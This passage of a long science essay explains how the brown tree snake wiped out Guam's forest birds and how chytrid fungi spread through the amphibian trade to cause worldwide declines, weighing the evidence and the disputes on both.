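Few people suspected the snake at first. The Ecological Society of America's *Brown Tree Snakes and Bird Extinctions on the Island of Guam* reports that the two popular explanations were disease and pesticides left over from the war, and that most researchers doubted a snake could harm so many birds. Habitat loss was another possible explanation, but by 1979 the native birds occupied only 5 to 10 per cent of their former range, even though plenty of suitable forest remained. Pesticide studies could not explain the pattern of losses either.

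In *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna* (1986), Julie Savidge, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, tested the disease theory. She first sampled domestic, native and introduced birds. She isolated no viruses, saw no parasites in the blood slides and found no sign of an epidemic in 105 carcasses. She then brought in healthy birds from the US mainland and nearby Saipan, exposed 106 of them to biting insects and other carriers of disease, and protected another 80. About a third received a drug that suppresses the immune system, to bring out any weak infection. Death rates in the exposed and protected groups did not differ significantly.

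These tests could not rule out an epidemic that had already ended in the south. But they made disease an unlikely cause of the decline then under way in the north, where an infection should still have been spreading.

Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, showed that the birds' decline matched the snake's spread across Guam. A disease introduced through the port could have produced a similar geographic pattern, so she also measured predation directly. At seven sites she hung 15 to 30 traps, each containing a live quail and fitted with a hinged door that let predators in but not out, and left them for up to 14 days. At three forest sites in northern Guam, snakes took the quail in 100, 90 and 72 per cent of the traps. They took few or none where wild bird populations were stable.

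A site near the flightline of Andersen Air Force Base in northern Guam provided something close to a before-and-after comparison. Savidge recorded no snake predation there in September 1984. By December, snakes were taking 56 per cent of the bait birds.

A caged quail cannot fly away, and snakes in forests that have already lost their birds may be hungrier than usual, so the percentages are not death rates for wild birds. Conry (1988), in *High Nest Predation by Brown Tree Snakes on Guam*, provides better evidence from 99 nests of the Philippine turtle dove, an introduced bird that was still common enough to study. He estimated that an egg in forest had a 0.3 per cent chance of producing a fledged chick. On steel aircraft shelters at the air base, the chance was 19.5 per cent in 1984 and 1985, and 2.5 per cent in 1986, after snakes had become common nearby. Conry followed only 12 forest nests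 and usually inferred a snake from an empty, undisturbed nest. However, the doves remained abundant on Cocos Island, an islet two kilometres off Guam that had no snakes at the time, which also suggests that snakes were responsible.

The decline of mammals is also evidence against the idea that disease killed the birds. When Savidge returned to field habitats that others had trapped before the snake arrived, she caught 94 per cent fewer small mammals, though they were still abundant in savanna where snakes were rare. Nearby islands without the snake had kept their birds. Together these findings leave little doubt that the snake caused the loss of Guam's forest birds. The case is weaker for the island's native bats, because people also hunted them and nobody had good records of two of the three species before they vanished.

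### Lizards kept the snakes going

The brown tree snake eats birds, eggs, lizards, rats and shrews. On Guam it eats mostly lizards, and it can grow to breeding size on them alone. McCoid found that snakes of average size or smaller were eating mainly three introduced lizard species. The National Research Council cites a 1995 survey of forest that still held more than 36 snakes per hectare, with nearly 400 lizards for each snake.

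Small lizards may also explain why the snake became so much more common on Guam than in its native range. Young snakes there seem to have trouble finding prey small enough to swallow, and many die before they can breed. Guam had lizards of the right size nearly everywhere, along with small birds that had no effective defence against a climbing snake.

Estimates of how many snakes this food supported vary. Savidge put the density in northern forests at about 16 per hectare. Rodda and colleagues concluded that one northern site had around 100 per hectare in 1985. People had caught 50 per hectare there, so Savidge's estimate was too low for at least that site. By 1988 the site's population had fallen to about 30 per cent of its 1985 level. In central Guam, where the birds had disappeared much earlier, densities still sometimes exceeded 50 per hectare.

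An example with an invented growth rate and kill rate shows how this fits the constant-kill model. Suppose that a bird population grows at r = 0.4 a year and that each snake per hectare adds 0.02 to the birds' yearly death rate. The birds can then withstand 20 snakes per hectare. At 100 per hectare, the death rate from snakes, k, is 2, and 10,000 birds dwindle to one in less than six years. The snakes then decline to perhaps 35 per hectare, which lowers k to 0.7, but this is still well above r, so any remaining birds continue to disappear. At a tenth of that density, roughly what the National Research Council gives for the native range, k would be 0.07 and the birds would be safe.

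So k was not constant on Guam, since the snakes did decline after the birds. But the snakes could also eat lizards, which kept k from falling far enough for the birds to recover. This is called hyperpredation. Snakes also reduce r by eating eggs. At Conry's forest figure, a pair of doves that nested six times a year and laid two eggs each time would fledge one chick every 28 years. A population breeding at that rate would die out even if snakes never killed an adult.

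Most of the birds that survived had nesting or roosting sites that snakes could not easily reach. The swiftlets use three caves, and the starlings live mainly in the built-up part of Andersen Air Force Base, where staff trap snakes. Introduced tree sparrows persist in towns but have not colonized the forest.

### Spiders, seedlings and power cuts

The loss of birds changed the forest. *The Role of Disease and Predation* had dealt with animals that snakes eat. Later researchers studied these wider effects by comparing Guam with Saipan, Tinian and Rota, neighbouring islands that still have most of their birds. *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* reported 40 times as many spiders on Guam as on those islands in the wet season and 2.3 times as many in the dry season. Birds eat spiders and compete with them for insects, so less predation or less competition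 could have helped the spiders.

About 70 per cent of the roughly 45 native tree species in the islands' limestone forest depend mainly on birds to carry their seeds. Seeds that fall beneath the parent tree often do badly. For two of these species, *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* estimated that the loss of birds had reduced the number of new seedlings by 61 to 92 per cent. *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* links the loss of fruit-eating birds to a decline in wild chilli, which islanders value as food. Sap-sucking insects and the non-native ants that feed on their sugary waste have also become more common, according to *Landscape-level bird loss increases the prevalence of honeydew-producing insects and non-native ants*.

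All these comparisons are between Guam, which has no forest birds, and two or three islands that do. Guam is also much larger and more heavily developed than its neighbours, and introduced deer and pigs eat its plants. The direction of the changes is therefore more certain than the exact figures, and it is what one would expect after the loss of animals that eat insects and spread seeds.

Snakes also cause hundreds of power cuts a year by climbing poles and electrical equipment. Space Daily's *Since 2021, Guam power crews have collected electrocuted brown tree snakes* (2026) explains that a snake's long body can touch two live wires at once and complete a circuit. Before 1985, more than 95 per cent of these cuts happened at night. More have since happened in the morning, perhaps because hungry snakes now hunt for longer. Some snakes have entered houses and bitten sleeping infants, a few of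 whom became seriously ill.

### Controlling the snakes and returning the birds

Nobody has eradicated the snake from Guam, and much of the effort goes into stopping it from spreading. The United States spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo leaving the island. People have found stowaway snakes, all believed to come from Guam, on other Pacific islands, in North America and as far away as Spain.

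Paracetamol, which is poisonous to the snakes, is the main means of killing them on a large scale in the forest. Helicopters drop dead mice that each contain 80 milligrams of it, packaged so that they catch in the canopy. *Guam fights its invasive brown tree snakes by dropping dead mice* (2026) reports that in one study, 11 of 30 radio-tagged snakes died during the treatment. That death rate is useful for reducing the population but far too low for eradication. Young snakes feed on lizards, so many of them probably don't eat the mice.

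Brown tree snakes have now reached Cocos Island, and baiting has failed there. The Wildlife Society's *When brown treesnakes don't take the bait* describes more than 2,400 bait nights (one bait left out for one night) in which no snake took any bait. Over 10,000 trap nights caught only one snake, though searchers were catching others by hand. Like the rats on Lord Howe, the snakes may have had so much natural food that they ignored the bait.

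Reducing snake numbers doesn't necessarily help the birds much. Researchers tracked 461 young starlings on Guam between 2019 and 2022, and 294 died. Virginia Tech (2024) reports that snakes killed 58 per cent of those and cats 30 per cent. The snakes failed to swallow about half of the birds they killed, and left them on the ground covered in saliva. Kastner, in *Ecology and conservation of the Såli (Micronesian Starling, Aplonis opaca)*, found that snake control did not improve the survival of young starlings, either over time or compared with areas without control.

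For now, conservationists are mostly releasing Guam's lost birds on other islands. They have established the Guam rail on Rota and Cocos, and in 2019 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved it from extinct in the wild (surviving only in captivity) to critically endangered. The snakes on Cocos now threaten the rails there.

Today's Guam kingfishers, or sihek, descend from 29 birds that biologists rescued in the 1980s. In September 2024, six sihek began living wild on Palmyra Atoll, about 1,000 miles south of Hawaii, according to the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Extinct in the Wild Sihek Released on Palmyra Atoll* (2024). They were the first in the wild for nearly 40 years. The population later grew to nine, and pairs laid their first eggs in 2025. The National Aviary's *Guam Kingfishers* reports that early eggs from two pairs were infertile, which is common for first-time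 parents. The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll* now describes the birds as breeding in the wild, and the organization's photographs include a newly hatched chick on the atoll.

The captive population is so small that it limits releases. Cincinnati Zoo's *First Sihek, aka Guam Kingfisher, Chick of 2025 Hatches* (2025) reported that managers had postponed the transfer planned for 2025 by a year to keep more birds in zoos. Four chicks hatched in Virginia in spring 2026 and four more at the National Aviary in Pittsburgh that year. In November, Z100 Portland's *Rare Oregon Zoo Bird Headed For Wild Release* (2026) announced that a kingfisher from Oregon would join those on Palmyra. Biologists aim to have up to 30 breeding pairs there before they try to bring the species back to Guam, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Biologists Rejoice as Extremely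 Rare Guam Kingfishers Lay Their First Wild Eggs*.

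## The chytrid fungus: how it kills amphibians and how trade spread it

The microscopic fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, has reached every continent that has amphibians. It causes chytridiomycosis, a skin disease that biologists have linked to declines in about 500 amphibian species, though some researchers dispute that count. A related fungus, *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, or Bsal, causes the same disease and is most dangerous to salamanders.

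Herpetologists recorded unexplained amphibian declines as early as the 1970s and recognised them as a worldwide problem in 1990, but nobody identified Bd as a cause until 1998. By then people had been shipping live frogs between continents for more than 60 years.

### From swimming spore to heart failure

Bd spreads as zoospores, single cells that swim with a whip-like tail and need water or a damp surface. A zoospore that reaches an amphibian settles on the skin, loses its tail and enters a skin cell. There it grows into a sac called a zoosporangium, divides into dozens of new zoospores and releases them through a tube that opens at the skin's surface. In the laboratory this takes four or five days. Some of the new zoospores swim away, while others settle on the same animal.

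Because of this reinfection, an animal that picks up only a few spores can become heavily infected without meeting another carrier. Suppose, for illustration, that each sac produces five more on the same frog every five days. After 30 days, one sac would have become more than 15,000. If the frog's immune system or skin shedding reduces the five to less than one, the infection dies out. A fairly small difference in defences can therefore decide whether an animal dies or recovers.

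Amphibians take in water and salts through the skin, so skin damage is far more dangerous to a frog than to a mammal. *Novel findings on the impact of chytridiomycosis on the cardiac function of anurans* summarises earlier experiments, which found that the skin thickens and stops working properly, sodium and potassium in the blood fall, and the heart stops. Some of the mechanism is still unclear. Bd also produces toxins that might harm several organs.

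Stress hormones may also contribute to the disease. *Host Stress Response Is Important for the Pathogenesis of the Deadly Amphibian Disease, Chytridiomycosis* describes a laboratory outbreak among Australian green tree frogs. The sick frogs had less sodium and potassium in their blood than infected frogs that still looked healthy, and more corticosterone, a hormone that helps regulate salts. This comparison can't show whether the hormone made the frogs ill or increased because they were ill.

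Wild frogs suffer similar damage. Biologists had been testing mountain yellow-legged frogs in California's Sierra Nevada since 1996, and first detected Bd in the study populations in 2004. The populations then fell by more than 75 per cent. *Pathophysiology in Mountain Yellow-Legged Frogs (Rana muscosa) during a Chytridiomycosis Outbreak* reports that the more fungus the frogs carried, the more their fluids and salts were disturbed. Salt loss and dehydration are also important in Bsal infections, as Sheley, Gray and colleagues (2023) found in *Electrolyte imbalances and dehydration play a key role in Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans chytridiomycosis*.

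### Why Bd outlasts its victims

*Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues, 2018) cites tests of about 1,300 amphibian species that found Bd in close to 700. With only one host species, a disease this deadly would soon run short of animals to infect.

Many of these hosts survive. Tadpoles catch Bd easily but generally don't die of it before they change into adults, because the fungus grows in skin that contains keratin and a tadpole has keratin only around its mouth. Tadpoles that spend a winter or more in the water can keep a pond infectious after most of the adults have died. Some adult frogs and salamanders also carry the fungus for long periods without obvious illness.

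Such carriers act as a reservoir for Bd. Because Bd can kill within weeks, Fenton and Pedersen's threshold implies that these carriers can wipe out a vulnerable species by infecting its members only slightly faster than the species reproduces.

Bd may persist outside amphibians. Moretta-Urdiales, McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bromeliads as environmental reservoirs for Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis and amphibian disease dynamics*, tested frogs and bromeliads in Ecuadorian forests. Bromeliads are plants that hold small pools of rainwater between their leaves. The researchers detected Bd on 23 per cent of the amphibians and in 11.3 per cent of the bromeliads. Tests for DNA in water can detect dead fungus, so a plant that tests positive might not be able to infect a frog. *Field Survey of Freshwater Invertebrates Reveals That Several Groups Are Potential Carriers of the Fungal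 Pathogen* reports that some freshwater invertebrates may also carry Bd. Carriers other than amphibians could help explain why biologists have kept finding Bd in new places since countries tightened controls on the amphibian trade.

### Tracing the deadliest lineage to Korea

Biologists long disagreed about whether Bd was new to the places where amphibians were dying. *Distribution and Genetic Diversity of the Amphibian Chytrid in Japan* describes both positions. The "novel pathogen" hypothesis is that trade had recently brought the fungus to animals with no defence against it. Under the "endemic pathogen" hypothesis, the fungus had been there all along, and environmental change had made the animals more susceptible.

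Preserved frogs can help settle the question for a particular place. At the Boracéia Biological Station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, frogs declined between 1979 and 1982. *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic* reports Bd in none of the tested frogs from before 1979, but in 58.8 per cent of those from the 1980s. Others have blamed the decline on climate change and extreme weather, which may have contributed, but the timing is good evidence that the fungus had recently invaded the site.

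O'Hanlon and colleagues used whole genomes to find out where the fungus came from. They needed live cultures, which are hard to get. Matthew Fisher, one of the study's leaders, told The Scientist that a trip to French Guiana produced three cultures from about 450 animals. The team assembled 234 genomes, 177 of them new, from every continent where Bd lives.

The genomes fell into four main lineages. The most widespread is Bd-GPL, the "global panzootic lineage", which biologists hold responsible for most declines. A panzootic is an animal epidemic that spreads across continents. The other three are Bd-Cape, which biologists first associated with Africa; Bd-Asia-1; and Bd-Asia-2/Bd-Brazil, from Brazil and East Asia. When the researchers exposed young common toads to several strains, Bd-GPL killed significantly more of them than Bd-Cape or Bd-Asia-1 did.

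The case for Korea depends mainly on genetic diversity. A fungus that has long lived in one region accumulates variation, and the few strains that leave take only part of it with them. Bd-Asia-1 strains differed from one another at about three times as many points in the genome as strains within any other lineage did. The lineage also shared more of its variation with the world's other Bd than any other lineage did. Its genomes looked like those of a long-settled population, and none of the animals that carried it were ill.

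However, the team had only eight strains of Bd-Asia-1, seven from wild South Korean frogs and one from the pet trade in Belgium. O'Hanlon and colleagues expect that Asia has much more unsampled variation. The evidence for an East Asian origin is therefore stronger than the evidence for a Korean one.

To estimate the age of Bd-GPL, the researchers used a molecular clock. If mutations accumulate at a steady rate of μ per site per year, two strains that differ at a fraction d of their sites shared an ancestor roughly

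t = d/(2μ)

years ago. The 2 is there because both lines have been changing since they split. Earlier estimates ranged from 100 to 26,000 years, partly because they relied on very different values of μ. O'Hanlon and colleagues estimated μ from strains of known age, since later strains should carry more mutations than earlier ones. They also concentrated on DNA that rarely recombines, because exchanges between strains distort the count. Their rate was more than 300 times the one behind the oldest estimate. Dividing that estimate, 26,400 years, by 300 gives 88 years.

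DNA from the cell nucleus gave an estimate of 1898, with a 95 per cent range from 1809 to 1941, and mitochondrial DNA gave 1962, with a range from 1859 to 1988. The study's summary gives the early twentieth century, which is a reasonable middle value but suggests more precision than the data allow. The trade in live amphibians was expanding during much of this period.

These dates are for the last common ancestor of the Bd-GPL strains in the study, and Bd itself is older. According to the Wildlife Society, the oldest known case is a museum specimen from Bolivia in 1863, and *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico* cites evidence of Bd in the United States in 1888 and Mexico in 1894. Milder lineages may have caused those infections, but the early dates make it unlikely that all Bd left Asia with twentieth-century trade.

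Many researchers still consider East Asia the most likely source of the fungus. *Early 1900s Detection of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Korean Amphibians* describes it as widespread in Asia but with no reported epidemics there. *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages*, published in 2026, also cites Asian hosts' tolerance of the fungus.

### The dispute over Bd-Brazil

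In a paper published online in October 2025, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that Bd-Brazil, the lineage found in Brazil and East Asia, arose in Brazil and travelled abroad with farmed bullfrogs. The 2018 study had concluded that Bd as a whole originated in Asia but did not establish which way this lineage had travelled. The new paper concerns only Bd-Brazil, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not dispute that Bd-GPL, which has done most of the damage, probably came from Asia.

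American bullfrogs first reached Brazil in 1935, too late to have brought Bd-Brazil there. Julião (2026) explains in *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil and spread around the world* that an earlier genetic study had placed the lineage in the country by 1916. (The Wildlife Society gives 1919.) Ribeiro's team also drew on tests of 2,280 museum specimens from around the world, 40 of which were positive. These tests were less useful for identifying the source because the researchers could often tell only whether Bd was present, not which lineage it was.

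The range of hosts also suggests a Brazilian origin. In Brazil the lineage infects at least ten frog species, many of which show no sign of disease. Elsewhere it has turned up much more recently, mostly in bullfrogs and other introduced species.

The researchers then examined 3,617 trade routes for frog meat among 48 countries and identified eight that could have carried Bd-Brazil abroad. Brazil exported frogs directly to the United States between 1991 and 2009, and the United States exported them to South Korea in 2004 and 2008. The researchers found no record of South Korean exports to the other affected countries.

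Trade records cannot show that any particular shipment was infected, and the early Brazilian specimens do not rule out that the fungus arrived by some route other than bullfrogs. Still, an old lineage in native frogs at one end of the trade and a recent one in farmed frogs at the other is roughly what we would expect if Brazil was the source. An old Brazilian lineage is also consistent with the late appearance of Bd at Boracéia, because the invader there may have been Bd-GPL.

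Scientists who worked on the 2018 paper have been fairly receptive to the new study. Five of them are among the ten authors SciTechDaily lists for it. One of the five, Luís Felipe Toledo, told The Wildlife Society that the Asian explanation for Bd-Brazil had never fully convinced him, and that the new paper had met some resistance. Bruce Waldman, who worked only on the earlier study, called the new evidence for Brazil "strong". He added that older records from several continents were "complicating a simple origin narrative".

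### Frogs for food, laboratories and pets

The food trade is the best-supported route for the spread of Bd. Farms crowd bullfrogs together, sometimes in untreated water from nearby streams, and bullfrogs often carry the fungus without becoming ill. European buyers take frozen legs, which pose little or no risk, but American buyers want live frogs. Researchers have found Bd-Brazil at a live frog market in Michigan and on a South Korean bullfrog farm, so both the lineage and its host match the recorded shipments. *Novel, panzootic and hybrid genotypes of amphibian chytridiomycosis associated with the bullfrog trade* (2012) also reports this lineage in Japan, mainly on invasive bullfrogs.

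The trade in laboratory frogs was once considered the most likely source of Bd. From the 1930s hospitals and laboratories imported African clawed frogs, at first for pregnancy tests and later for research. *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus* (Weldon, du Preez and colleagues, 2004) proposed that Bd came from southern Africa, where clawed frogs carried it and biologists had seen no countrywide decline. Genetic evidence now suggests that Bd came from Asia, and the American records from the nineteenth century predate the laboratory trade. Bd also became much more common in Africa fairly recently. *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus (Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis) in the Kihansi Spray Toad* cites a survey of 4,623 African amphibians in which the infection rate rose from 3.2 per cent before 2000 to nearly 19 per cent afterwards. Clawed frogs could still have spread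 Bd between continents, but the evidence that Bd began with them is now weak.

Pet amphibians have carried Bd too, including the Bd-Asia-1 strain from Belgium. O'Hanlon and colleagues found every main lineage among traded amphibians, and ten cases of traded animals carrying strains from outside the region. They also found closely related strains in wild amphibians on different continents, which suggests that the fungus recently moved long distances but doesn't show which trade was responsible.

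People also transport amphibians by accident. Asian common toads reached Madagascar in mining equipment, much as snakes reached Guam in salvaged military cargo. Once Bd is in a region, fog, rainwater and midges that feed on frogs may spread it further.

People in these trades could spread Bd without knowing it existed. Before 1998 an exporter could not have tested for it, and even one who shipped only healthy-looking frogs might have sent infected ones. Infected animals continued to cross borders after scientists identified the fungus, even after the World Organisation for Animal Health listed it in 2008.

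Trade controls are still useful even though Bd is already widespread. Karen Lips, a biologist at the University of Maryland, told The Scientist that one horse may have bolted but "there are other horses in the barn". O'Hanlon and colleagues found three hybrids between Bd lineages, so newly arrived strains can hybridize with those already present.

### Bsal in Europe and the limits on salamander imports

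Bsal has spread much less widely than Bd, so prevention could still make a large difference. The fungus comes from Asia, and the pet trade probably brought it to Europe. Biologists discovered it in the Netherlands in 2013, but Böning, Lötters and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent Strategies to Mitigate the Effects of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans, Europe*, estimate that it has been on the continent for two decades. They count at least 130 outbreaks in the wild across Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. Bsal seems to spread only 5 to 16 kilometres a year by itself, but it has also jumped long distances, probably with human help.

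Since April 2021 the European Union's Animal Health Law has required member states to monitor Bsal and prevent its spread. Bsal is the only one of the law's 64 listed diseases that affects wildlife alone. Enforcement is weak, according to Böning and colleagues. Most member states still don't require health certificates for traded amphibians. Researchers have tested about nine times as many wild amphibians as captive ones, although captive animals are a major route for the disease. The EU spent about €215 million on African swine fever between 2014 and 2023, and €900,000 on controlling Bsal.

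A quick response can help. After an outbreak in Catalonia in 2018, rigorous measures contained the infection at least temporarily.

In January 2016, although no Bsal had been found in the United States, the US Fish and Wildlife Service banned imports of 201 salamander species under the Lacey Act, which covers harmful wildlife. In July 2026, Böning and colleagues described American policy as highly effective at reducing imports of known and suspected carriers. The country has tested more than 100,000 samples from wild amphibians, and Bsal is not known to occur there.

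The ban may have prevented an invasion, but no one can know whether Bsal would have arrived by now without it. Restrictions on salamanders also leave a gap, because frogs can carry the fungus. Cuts to American science programmes have made future research funding uncertain. The pet industry has shown more interest in pathogen-free animals, and a new non-profit plans to certify them. In one survey, American customers were willing to pay 75 per cent more for a pet amphibian free of Bsal and other pathogens.

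### The Santa Marta refuge

The Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta, a mountain range in northern Colombia, may still have a chance to keep Bd out. It has at least 48 amphibian species, 25 of which live nowhere else. Between 2021 and 2025 an international team tested animals and water at 34 sites in the mountains and the surrounding lowlands, and found no Bd. The team took "more than 2,210" skin swabs according to Fortich's *El hongo que causó un “apocalipsis” de anfibios* (2026), and 2,212 according to *En Colombie, un massif où le champignon qui décime les grenouilles* (2026), from the AI-produced newspaper Le Courrier de France.

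If 1 per cent of amphibians throughout the area carried Bd, that many random swabs would almost certainly have found it. A new, local invasion would be much easier to miss, because the survey averaged only about 65 swabs per site. Even with a perfect test, 65 swabs would miss an infection in 1 per cent of a site's animals about half the time (0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52). The survey is strong evidence against a widespread infection but cannot rule out a very recent arrival.

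Other evidence also suggests that Bd never swept through the range. *Epidemiological surveillance and amphibian assemblage* (Rueda-Solano, Flechas and colleagues, 2016) reported neither Bd nor mass deaths there. Genomes from a local harlequin toad also show no sign of a population crash, though they came from only 19 animals at one site.

The conservation group Re:wild had suggested that Santa Marta's harlequin toads were coexisting with Bd. A simpler explanation, based on the survey, is that they survived because they hadn't been exposed to it. Yet one species may be fairly tolerant. In infection trials, none of nine harlequin toads died and two cleared the fungus, according to Le Courrier de France, although infections were increasing again in five others when the trial ended. All six infected frogs of a stream-dwelling species, *Cryptobatrachus boulengeri*, reached the final stage of the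 disease within seven weeks. Most of the salamanders survived, but the amount of fungus on them kept growing, so they could become a reservoir that infects the frogs.

The hot, dry lowland around the mountains is probably the barrier to Bd-GPL, but it may not be enough, since the team detected the fungus only about 20 kilometres away, in the northernmost foothills of the Andes. Climate models suggest that much of Santa Marta would suit the fungus. idw's *Letztes Refugium vor tödlichem Amphibienpilz in Kolumbien bedroht* (2026) reports that the researchers want visitors to disinfect their shoes, tyres and equipment before entering the region. They also recommend regular testing and preparations to protect the most vulnerable species, because people can do very little about a virulent strain once it is established in the wild.

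## How many amphibian species the fungus has destroyed

The most widely cited estimate is that chytridiomycosis has contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, about 6.5 per cent of those described (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019, *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*). Of the 501, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild and another 124 have lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers.

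Scheele and colleagues drew on the Red List, published studies and amphibian specialists worldwide. They sorted declining species into five classes, from a loss of under 20 per cent to confirmed extinction. They attributed a decline to chytridiomycosis if someone had diagnosed fatal infections in wild animals. Without such a diagnosis, they looked for other signs of the disease, such as declines in other amphibians at the same place.

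Most of the evidence is retrospective because declines peaked in the 1980s and scientists did not discover Bd until 1998. A smaller peak followed in the early 2000s, mainly in western South America. Of the 501 species that declined, 228 are from Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, 200 are from South America, and none are from Asia. Bsal caused only one of the declines, that of the fire salamander.

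Large amphibians that live in permanently wet places and depend on water all year declined the most. Bd dies when it dries out. Large species also generally take longer to mature, so their populations recover more slowly from deaths. Species with wide ranges declined less, possibly because some of their populations live where the fungus does poorly. It is also easier to confirm that a species has disappeared if it lived in only a few places.

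The total is higher than those for cats (430) and rodents (420), but it includes mild declines, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The disease was the main cause of decline for many amphibians, while for others it added to the harm from habitat loss, climate change or other invasive species.

By 2019, only 60 of the 501 species (12 per cent) showed signs of recovery, while 197 (39 per cent) were still declining. Among the 292 surviving species whose population trends were known, those shares were about 20 per cent and two-thirds. Most recoveries were small increases in individual populations. Scheele and colleagues estimated that an otherwise typical species that had lost more than 90 per cent of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovery.

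### The dispute over the evidence

Scheele and colleagues rated the evidence linking each decline to the disease on a scale from 1 to 4. Level 1 meant expert opinion alone, levels 2 and 3 meant one or several lines of correlative evidence, and level 4 meant sound sampling before and after the decline. Only 23 species reached level 4. About 84 per cent were at level 2 or 3, and nearly 12 per cent were at level 1.

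In a formal comment on the study, Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce these ratings from the published data table. They got different results for more than half, and many species dropped from level 3 to the rating for expert opinion alone. In the columns for correlative evidence, 22 per cent of the cells were blank or contained unclear entries such as "likely (no data)". For more than three-quarters of the level 4 species, the cited references did not clearly support the rating. The only reference for 21 species at levels 2 and 3 was a survey of expert opinion.

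The critics accepted the use of experts but wanted a record of what each expert knew and how the group had checked it, since people who study a threatened animal have an interest in others taking the threat seriously. They also pointed out that some of the cited references gave other causes.

In *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020), Scheele and colleagues replied that the columns Lambert's team used listed only easily categorised evidence. The ratings also drew on 454 references and, in some cases, on expert judgement that the group had cross-checked. They said the critics had overlooked eight worked examples in the original data.

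They also defended their use of older papers that attributed declines to other causes. A 1989 paper, for instance, noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, but nobody could have tested them for Bd then, and later research showed that the disease was involved. According to the reply, the critics' method was so narrow that it cast doubt even on well-documented cases, such as the collapse of salamander populations in northern Europe from Bsal.

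The reply gives good reason not to treat the critics' lower ratings as better estimates, since a missing entry in a table doesn't mean the disease was absent. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint about reproducibility, because an outsider still can't retrace the judgement behind many of the ratings. The figure of 501 is therefore an expert estimate, and it is more reliable as a rough total than as evidence that the fungus caused any particular decline.

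Both sides agree that chytridiomycosis has "irrefutably" harmed amphibians and that the evidence already justifies action. Lambert and colleagues did not propose a different total.

Researchers are still investigating why individual species declined. The Jambato harlequin frog was widespread in the Ecuadorian Andes before 1985 and had vanished by 1988. In *Museum insights for conservation*, Coloma, Wang and colleagues used museum records and DNA to examine whether Bd, climate change or both contributed to its decline.

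### El Copé before and after 2004

The best way to link a decline to the fungus is to sample the same place before, during and after the fungus arrives. Biologists did this at El Copé, a cloud forest in central Panama. They did not find the fungus there before 2004. The forest had 74 amphibian species at that time, and 30 of them disappeared after the fungus arrived.

*Evolutionary ecology of host competence after a chytrid outbreak* (Longo, Lips and Zamudio, 2023) analysed 898 skin swabs from before and during the outbreak, and 89 more from 2008 and 2010. During the outbreak, 72 per cent of animals from species that later disappeared were infected, compared with 48 per cent from species that survived. The odds of infection were about four times as high for animals whose young develop in water as for those that breed on land.

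An earlier model had estimated each species' chance of decline at El Copé from its habits and range, and from what had happened to amphibians at other sites in Costa Rica and Panama. Species with a higher estimated chance of decline generally had more infected animals and heavier infections. A correct forecast alone would not show that the disease was the cause, because the same traits can make a species vulnerable to habitat loss or climate change. But the researchers had also recorded the fungus arriving and the infections spreading as the animals disappeared.

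The harlequin frog *Atelopus varius* contributed most to the outbreak. These frogs were very common, 97 per cent of them were infected at the peak, and they carried on average about 40 times as much fungus as two other common species. Heavily infected frogs shed more spores, so this species probably infected many others before it disappeared from the site in 2005. By 2008 infections were much lighter, but the surviving species had not returned to their former numbers.

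The loss of 30 species at El Copé does not mean that 30 species are extinct, since a species can survive elsewhere.

### The museum frogs of Boracéia

Few other sites have such records, but preserved animals can fill some of the gaps. *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, the October 2026 study of Brazil's Boracéia station by Jack Boyette and colleagues, relied mainly on frogs that Smithsonian curator Ronald Heyer collected on five trips between 1975 and 1988. Heyer's team had reported that six species declined drastically between 1979 and 1982, five apparently vanished and 16 remained stable.

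Boyette and colleagues found Bd in none of 230 frogs from before the die-off and in 57 of 97 frogs from after it. If even 2 per cent of the earlier frogs had carried detectable Bd, the chance of 230 negative results would have been about 1 per cent (0.98²³⁰ ≈ 0.01).

Old specimens can give misleading results. Fungal DNA can spread between frogs stored in the same jar, so the team swabbed 33 jars and found no fungal DNA. DNA also breaks up with age, which could hide old infections, but the fragments in specimens from the 1970s were on average longer than the stretch the test looks for. Pathologists who did not know the DNA results examined skin from 55 of the frogs. They saw the fungus in 14 of 15 heavily infected animals, 8 of 15 lightly infected ones and none of the 25 that had tested negative.

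The study tested 327 frogs, 21 of them from the 1940s, but reports of it give different numbers of specimens. The paper also counts 364 DNA extractions, which include 33 jar swabs and four blank controls. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) mentions "more than 370 museum specimens", which matches neither figure. The university may have added all 51 of the study's control tests to the frogs, which would give 378, but it doesn't explain its number.

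Political instability and high fuel prices kept collectors away from 1978 to 1982, so there are no samples from the die-off. The fungus could have arrived just after the frogs declined, but the outbreak at El Copé makes this less likely, because it shows that Bd can cause a similar collapse within months. A second museum study, *Rapid emergence of an amphibian pathogen coincided with historic amphibian declines in the Neotropics* (2026), used Ecuadorian specimens from 1950 to 2010. Boyette and colleagues cite it as evidence that Bd reached Ecuador in 1974, a few years before the losses at Boracéia.

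The samples also support the idea that Bd-GPL, the lineage behind most declines worldwide, was the invader at Boracéia. Every sample from 1983 that the team could identify was Bd-GPL. Bd-Brazil first appeared in 1984 and was the more common of the two by 1988.

### Why the declining frogs tested negative

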